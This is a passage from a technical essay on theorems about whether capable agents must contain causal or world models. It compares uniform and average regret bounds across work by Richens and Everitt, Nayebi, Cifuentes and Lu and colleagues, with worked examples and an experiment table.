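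Failure is harder to interpret, because an uninformed agent can fail despite having a perfect model. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, their average is usually close to +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Suppose an attack subtracts 0.06 from every feature when the average is positive and adds 0.06 when it is negative. Of two agents with the same complete knowledge of the original distribution, one that knows about the attack can reverse its usual answer and be right about 99.7% of the time, while one that doesn't will keep its usual answer and be right about 0.3% of the time. No single rule would do well both with and without the attack, because the altered inputs of one class look almost exactly like ordinary inputs of the other.

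This excuse is less convincing for photographs, because people can usually give the right answer whether or not anyone has attacked the image. If a classifier can do the same, it doesn't need to know which shift has occurred. Its failure then shows that its policy isn't robust, but not whether the network contains accurate information that it fails to use.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no description of their task or environment and must rely on their past observations. Researchers therefore can't recover a model by comparing an agent's policies for different descriptions, so the paper looks for the model in the agent's memory. This setting is closer to that of an attacked system, but a classifier that handles each image separately has no memory of earlier images from which to infer that it is under attack.

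### What follows when the agent fails

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret under every local intervention, its policies determine an accurate causal model. An ordinary image classifier doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem implies nothing about what it has learned. It would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier has no causal model, because the theorem doesn't rule out causal models in agents that fail the condition.

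An agent can fail badly and still have the relevant structure. Suppose that an agent always chooses the worse of two options. Its regret is as high as possible, but anyone who knows that it does this can reverse its choices and recover the same model as from an optimal agent. Richens and colleagues describe a more realistic agent that has learned an accurate model but makes mistakes when it plans. Their method might fail to recover this agent's model, while examining its internal activity might succeed.

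Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for every local intervention. But an agent with such a model may still not work out that policy or follow it. High regret is therefore evidence that an agent either lacks an accurate model or doesn't use it well, and the theorems don't show which.

Each theorem does imply that an agent without the structure must fail somewhere. For the theorem about goals, we can calculate how large the failure must be. Suppose that goals go up to depth 101, the true probability is 0.5, and the estimate from the agent's choices is wrong by 0.1. The error formula then gives a failure rate of at least 0.5, so on at least one of those goals the agent succeeds at most half as often as the best possible agent.

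That goal may never come up in practice. Similarly, a classifier whose policies don't determine a causal model must have high regret under some shift, but that shift might be large or unlikely. The theorem doesn't imply that tiny changes to nearly every photograph will cause errors, which researchers discovered by experiment.

### Why a proof might start from the worst case

The main defence of assuming success in every situation is that it makes a first theorem much easier to prove, though hardly any real agent meets the assumption. A uniform bound lets the prover choose which goals to examine, because the agent must do well on all of them. With 50 trials, the proof about either-or goals examines 51 values of k for each probability. If those 51 goals were among a million equally likely ones, an agent could fail all of them and still have an average failure rate of 0.0051%. A proof that assumed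 only a low average failure rate would have to show that the goals it relied on had enough weight in the average.

A uniform bound also doesn't depend on how likely each goal or shift is, which nobody knows for a general-purpose agent. Worst-case analysis of algorithms has the same advantage. Both newer theorems compare the agent with the best possible one, so it doesn't have to succeed where no agent could. They apply to any agent that meets the bound, whatever its design or training.

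This is a good reason to prove the worst-case theorem before trying to weaken its assumptions, but it doesn't suggest that trained systems satisfy those assumptions. Richens and Everitt suggest that agents trained to maximise reward across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model, because they can't generalise without one. They add that an agent still can't learn the model if its training data contain too little information to identify it.

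Even when the data are sufficient, an agent may have very little incentive to learn to handle shifts that are rare or absent in training. Training usually rewards average performance, so the agent can earn nearly all of the available reward while failing under those shifts. In Frei and colleagues' cluster problem, for instance, gradient descent produced a fragile classifier from data that were sufficient for a robust one.

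## What can be inferred from average success

Low average regret is a more realistic assumption than low regret on every goal. An agent that meets it may still have to contain an approximate world model, but that model could be badly wrong in places.

### An experiment with agents that fail some goals

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that violate the main assumption of their theorem. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state could lead to at most 5 states. They trained each agent on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The agent estimated the transition probabilities from these steps and used its estimates to plan.

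The researchers then tried to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. They used simpler either-or goals than in their proof. For each goal, the agent had to choose between making a transition succeed n times in a row and making it fail k times in a row. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice gives an estimate of the transition's probability.

At every training length and every goal depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. This table gives their mean error:

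| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Asking the same agent about goals deeper than 50 hardly helped, but more training helped a lot. Richens and colleagues also measured each agent's ability by the greatest depth n at which its average regret was at most 0.04. The mean error fell roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem for uniform regret.

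An agent can fail a goal completely and still have an accurate model. Suppose a transition has probability 0.5, but the agent estimates it at 0.52. The agent has to choose between 300 successes in a row and 268 failures in a row. By its estimate the successes are slightly more likely, so it chooses them, but they are actually about four billion times less likely. Its regret on this goal is practically 1, although its estimate is off by only 0.02. Regret is measured relative to the best achievable chance of success, so it can be extreme even on a goal that no agent would ever achieve in practice.

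The experiment therefore shows that an agent can fail completely on some goals and still have a good model. It can't show that low average regret requires a good model, because every agent had an explicit model by design. The method also seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. With 10,000 training steps, an agent sees each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03 from sampling alone.

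The environment is also very small, with 2,000 transition probabilities (20 states × 5 actions × 20 next states), at least three quarters of which are zero.

### How average regret limits wrong bets

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that low average regret does imply an approximate model, whatever the agent's design. The proof starts from a single bet. An agent has two options, which succeed with probability ½ + m and ½ − m, and it picks the worse one with probability w. Its chance of success is ½ + m − 2mw, so its regret, as a share of the best possible chance, is

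regret = w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

For example, if m = 0.25, the options succeed 75% and 25% of the time. An agent that always picks the worse one has a regret of 0.67, and an agent that picks it 3% of the time has a regret of 0.02. When m is close to zero, picking the worse option costs almost nothing, so the agent's regret reveals very little about its choices. Nayebi therefore sets a cutoff γ between 0 and ½. On any bet with m at or above γ,

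w ≤ regret / c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

The theorem applies this to the either-or goals in the proof by Richens and colleagues, where the agent bets on whether a transition will occur at most k times or more than k times in n trials. The agent may now choose at random, and only its mean regret over all transitions and all values of k has to be low. The proof then estimates each transition probability P:

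1. For each k from 0 to n, record how likely the agent is to bet on "more than k".
2. Add up these probabilities, subtract ½ and divide by n. For an agent that always bet correctly, the sum would equal the median number of successes, which is close to nP.
3. Treat every bet with m below γ as if the agent had got it wrong. These bets all have k close to nP, and there are at most about 2t√(nP(1 − P)) of them, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).
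4. Use the formula for w to limit the wrong choices on all the other bets.

If the mean regret is at most R, the mean error over all the transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + R/c

plus a term of order 1/n. With γ = 0.25, n = 10,000 and R = 0.02, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. The limit is then 0.017 + 0.03, or about 0.047, ignoring the last term.

Under a uniform bound, deeper goals can make the error arbitrarily small, even for an agent with a high failure rate. Here, deeper goals shrink only the t/√n term. The other term, R/c, stays above R at any depth because c is always less than 1.

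### What the average leaves out

An agent can meet the average bound and still be completely wrong about some transitions, so this floor isn't just a weakness of the proof. In an environment with 2,000 transition probabilities, as in the experiment, a mean error of 0.047 would by itself allow up to 94 of them to be entirely wrong (estimated as 0 when the truth is 1, or the reverse) if the rest were exact. The limit on regret is stricter, and an average of 0.02 allows only about 40, because each entirely wrong estimate gives a regret of about 1 on nearly all of its bets.

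Forty wrong entries out of 2,000 can mean that the agent is wrong about 20 of the 100 pairs of state and action. Suppose that the environment is deterministic, so that each pair always leads to one particular next state. For each pair the agent gets wrong, it has two wrong entries, one for the true next state and one for the state it predicts. The average error is still small because most of the 2,000 entries are zeros that the agent gets right. The agent can still complete the other goals, since they have no time limit and even random movement eventually reaches every state.

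Some facts about the environment would stay hidden even if the agent's regret were zero. Nayebi gives an example with two actions and two possible next states, each labeled 0 and 1. In one environment, a coin toss alone decides the next state. In the other, action 1 reverses the result of the toss. Each next state has probability ½ after either action in both environments, so the best bets are the same. But if an agent takes action 0 and reaches state 1, action 1 would also have led to state 1 in the first environment, whereas it would have led to state 0 in the second. The transition probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened under the other action.

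### Whether the tests can reveal an error

The theorem about transitions weights every transition and every k equally, but a real evaluation may concentrate on a few kinds of task. Nayebi's results for partially observed environments, where the agent sees only part of the state, allow any distribution over tests. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a possible outcome, and the agent bets on whether the outcome will occur.

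Let q be the share of tests on which m is at least γ, so that one answer is clearly better. On those tests, the agent's average probability of betting wrongly is at most

R/(q · c)

With R = 0.02 and γ = 0.25 as before, this gives:

| Share of tests with a clear answer (q) | Limit on wrong bets in those tests |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 3% | 100% |

In the last row, the agent could get every clear test wrong. Nayebi therefore assumes that clear tests have enough weight and that "yes" and "no" are each correct on enough of them. If "yes" were nearly always right, an agent could score well by always betting "yes".

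A similar result applies to memory. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical, and the right bet depends on which corridor it is in. If its memory doesn't distinguish them, it has to bet the same way in both and will often be wrong in one. Nayebi proves that the robot's average regret is at least c/2 times the weight of such conflicts in the evaluation. With γ = 0.25, c/2 is one third, so if the average regret is 0.02, the conflicts have a weight of at most 6%.

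Bets on whether an outcome will occur reveal only whether its probability is above or below one half. To estimate the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the outcome and betting on a lottery, and repeats the offer with K different chances of winning the lottery. Varying these chances serves the same purpose as varying the price of the forecaster's rain ticket. The mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2R + 1/(4K²), where R is the average regret. With R = 0.02 and ten lotteries, this bound is 0.0425, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Lowering that limit to about 0.02 would require an average regret of about 0.0002 and many more lotteries.

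Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes situations that its goals never test. Another of the paper's results has the same restriction. Any two agents whose regret approaches zero and whose memories store nothing unnecessary must divide past experiences into the same groups, but only among the experiences that the evaluation covers.

### Success on every goal in a smaller set

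Another way to weaken the uniform assumption is to keep a limit on every goal but include fewer goals. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is stated for all goals up to a given depth, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. The number of these goals still grows exponentially with depth, but far more slowly. The error also shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n. This result covers only deterministic agents, and when they aren't optimal, the proof needs a failure rate below one half.

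For agents that do choose at random, Cifuentes goes back to the larger set of goals and again requires a failure rate δ below one half. The reason is that an agent can toss a coin on every either-or goal. It then picks the better option half the time, so it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the environment. For δ below one half, the error after n trials is at most

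√(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

With P = 0.5 and 100 trials, this limit is about 0.08 for δ = 0.1 and 0.12 for δ = 0.4.

The result holds even if the agent can't see the state at all, which Cifuentes admits is somewhat counterintuitive. This is because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. Only the agent's first choice requires any knowledge of the probabilities. After that, it can move at random and still do as well as any other agent, sometimes without knowing that it has succeeded. Nayebi's tests refer only to what the agent can observe, and observations alone may not determine the underlying transition probabilities.

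### Checking one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent can succeed on every goal, so researchers should look for the parts of the environment that an agent models well. Their impossibility result covers agents that don't choose at random, base each action only on the goal and the current state, and fall short of the best possible performance on some goal. For any failure rate below 100%, there is a deeper goal on which such an agent does worse.

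The proof repeats the goal that the agent handles imperfectly. Suppose the agent succeeds at this goal 99% as often as the best possible agent. If a longer goal requires it to return to the start and succeed 459 times in a row, it succeeds less than 1% as often as the best possible agent, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01.

This doesn't contradict the theorems about uniform success, which apply only up to a fixed depth. The conditions are also restrictive. The proof assumes that the agent makes the same mistake in every repetition, although an agent that can see the whole goal might act differently. An agent without memory also always takes the same action in the same state while it pursues a given goal, so it fails any goal that requires first one action and then another in that state. Lu and colleagues later describe the result as covering any non-optimal agent, which is more than they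 prove. Their practical point, that agents are better in some parts of an environment than in others, is plausible even without this result.

The main theorem concerns a single transition with probability P. The agent chooses between making the transition occur exactly r times in n trials and making it occur exactly r + 1 times. The best possible agent chooses based on whether P is above or below (r + 1)/(n + 1). With nine trials, these thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If the agent prefers three occurrences to both two and four, P must lie between 0.3 and 0.4, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.35.

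An agent with a failure rate of at most δ on all these choices, where δ is below one half, can switch somewhat too early or too late. The error for that transition is then at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5 and 100 trials, the limit is 0.005 for δ = 0, 0.037 for δ = 0.1 and 0.092 for δ = 0.2. Like the average bound, it falls to zero with deeper goals only if δ does too. But it is guaranteed for one particular transition, and the agent's failures on goals that involve other transitions don't weaken it.

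However, the certification procedure needs the true probability P to determine where the agent meets the condition. It calculates the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices and a failure rate of δ, and certifies the transition only if P lies within that range. Lu and colleagues suggest getting P, or a reliable estimate of it, from a simulator, recorded data or separate measurements. The procedure can therefore be used to audit an agent in a known environment, but it can't be used to find the probabilities of an unknown one.

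In Lu and colleagues' experiments in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the error on certified transitions fell as the goals became deeper, while the error on uncertified ones stayed high. Some of this difference is built in, because the certification procedure uses the true probabilities to reject transitions that the agent seems to have got wrong. A demonstration in a maze with 625 states is more informative about planning. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified ones. This is a single demonstration with hand-picked locations, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

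Outside the certified transitions, an agent's behaviour can be misleading. Suppose the best possible agent achieves a set of goals of depth 10 80% of the time, and another agent succeeds less than half as often. Lu and colleagues argue that someone could construct a false model of the environment in which the weaker agent has a failure rate of at most 10%. That model would be wrong about at least one transition by more than 0.017. An observer who assumed the agent was competent could therefore mistake its errors for facts about the environment. Lu and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows of the uncertified transitions, because bad planning could also explain its failures.

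### From an average premise to an average conclusion

The classifier from the first section, which answers with the sign of the average of 10,000 weak features, has zero regret on unaltered inputs because no classifier does better on them. It therefore fully satisfies a premise about average regret. When an adversary shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, the classifier's regret is almost 1, because an agent that knew about the shift could reverse the classifier's answer. But if the adversary shifts only one input in 10,000, the classifier's average regret is about 0.0001, far below the 0.02 in the example from Nayebi's theorem.

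We can infer from a low average error that the classifier has captured how the features relate to the label in unaltered inputs, but not that it would still give the right answers after the inputs are shifted.

The same holds for any average bound. Suppose someone changes an agent's behaviour on tasks that make up 0.01% of the evaluation. Regret on each task lies between 0 and 1, so average regret changes by at most 0.0001. If the original agent met the bound by at least that margin, the altered agent meets it too. Anything that follows from the bound alone must then be true of both agents, so the bound implies nothing about how either behaves on those tasks. A uniform bound is different because failing a single task can violate it.

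A premise about average success therefore supports only a conclusion about average success. This is an inference from the example and the form of the theorems. Nayebi comes close to stating it in a remark about untested situations but does not prove it.

One reply is that a conclusion about the average is often good enough. In the worked example, a mean error of 0.047 means that at least three quarters of the transition probabilities are accurate to within 0.2. If the agent's future tasks come from the same distribution as the evaluation, we already know from its average regret how far it will fall short on average, and rare failures may be acceptable. Lu and colleagues add that success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting a form. An agent can complete its tasks even if it is wrong about everything it never relies on.

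This reply is convincing for an agent whose tasks stay much the same, but it fails if the exceptions become common. An attacker can raise a failure rate of one in 10,000 to nearly 100% by shifting every input. A long plan can have a similar effect without an attacker. If every route to a goal passes through one transition, an error there can ruin every attempt, even though the average covers 2,000 transitions. Many of Nayebi's results hold for any distribution over tests, so evaluators can give such a transition more weight, but only if they already know it matters.
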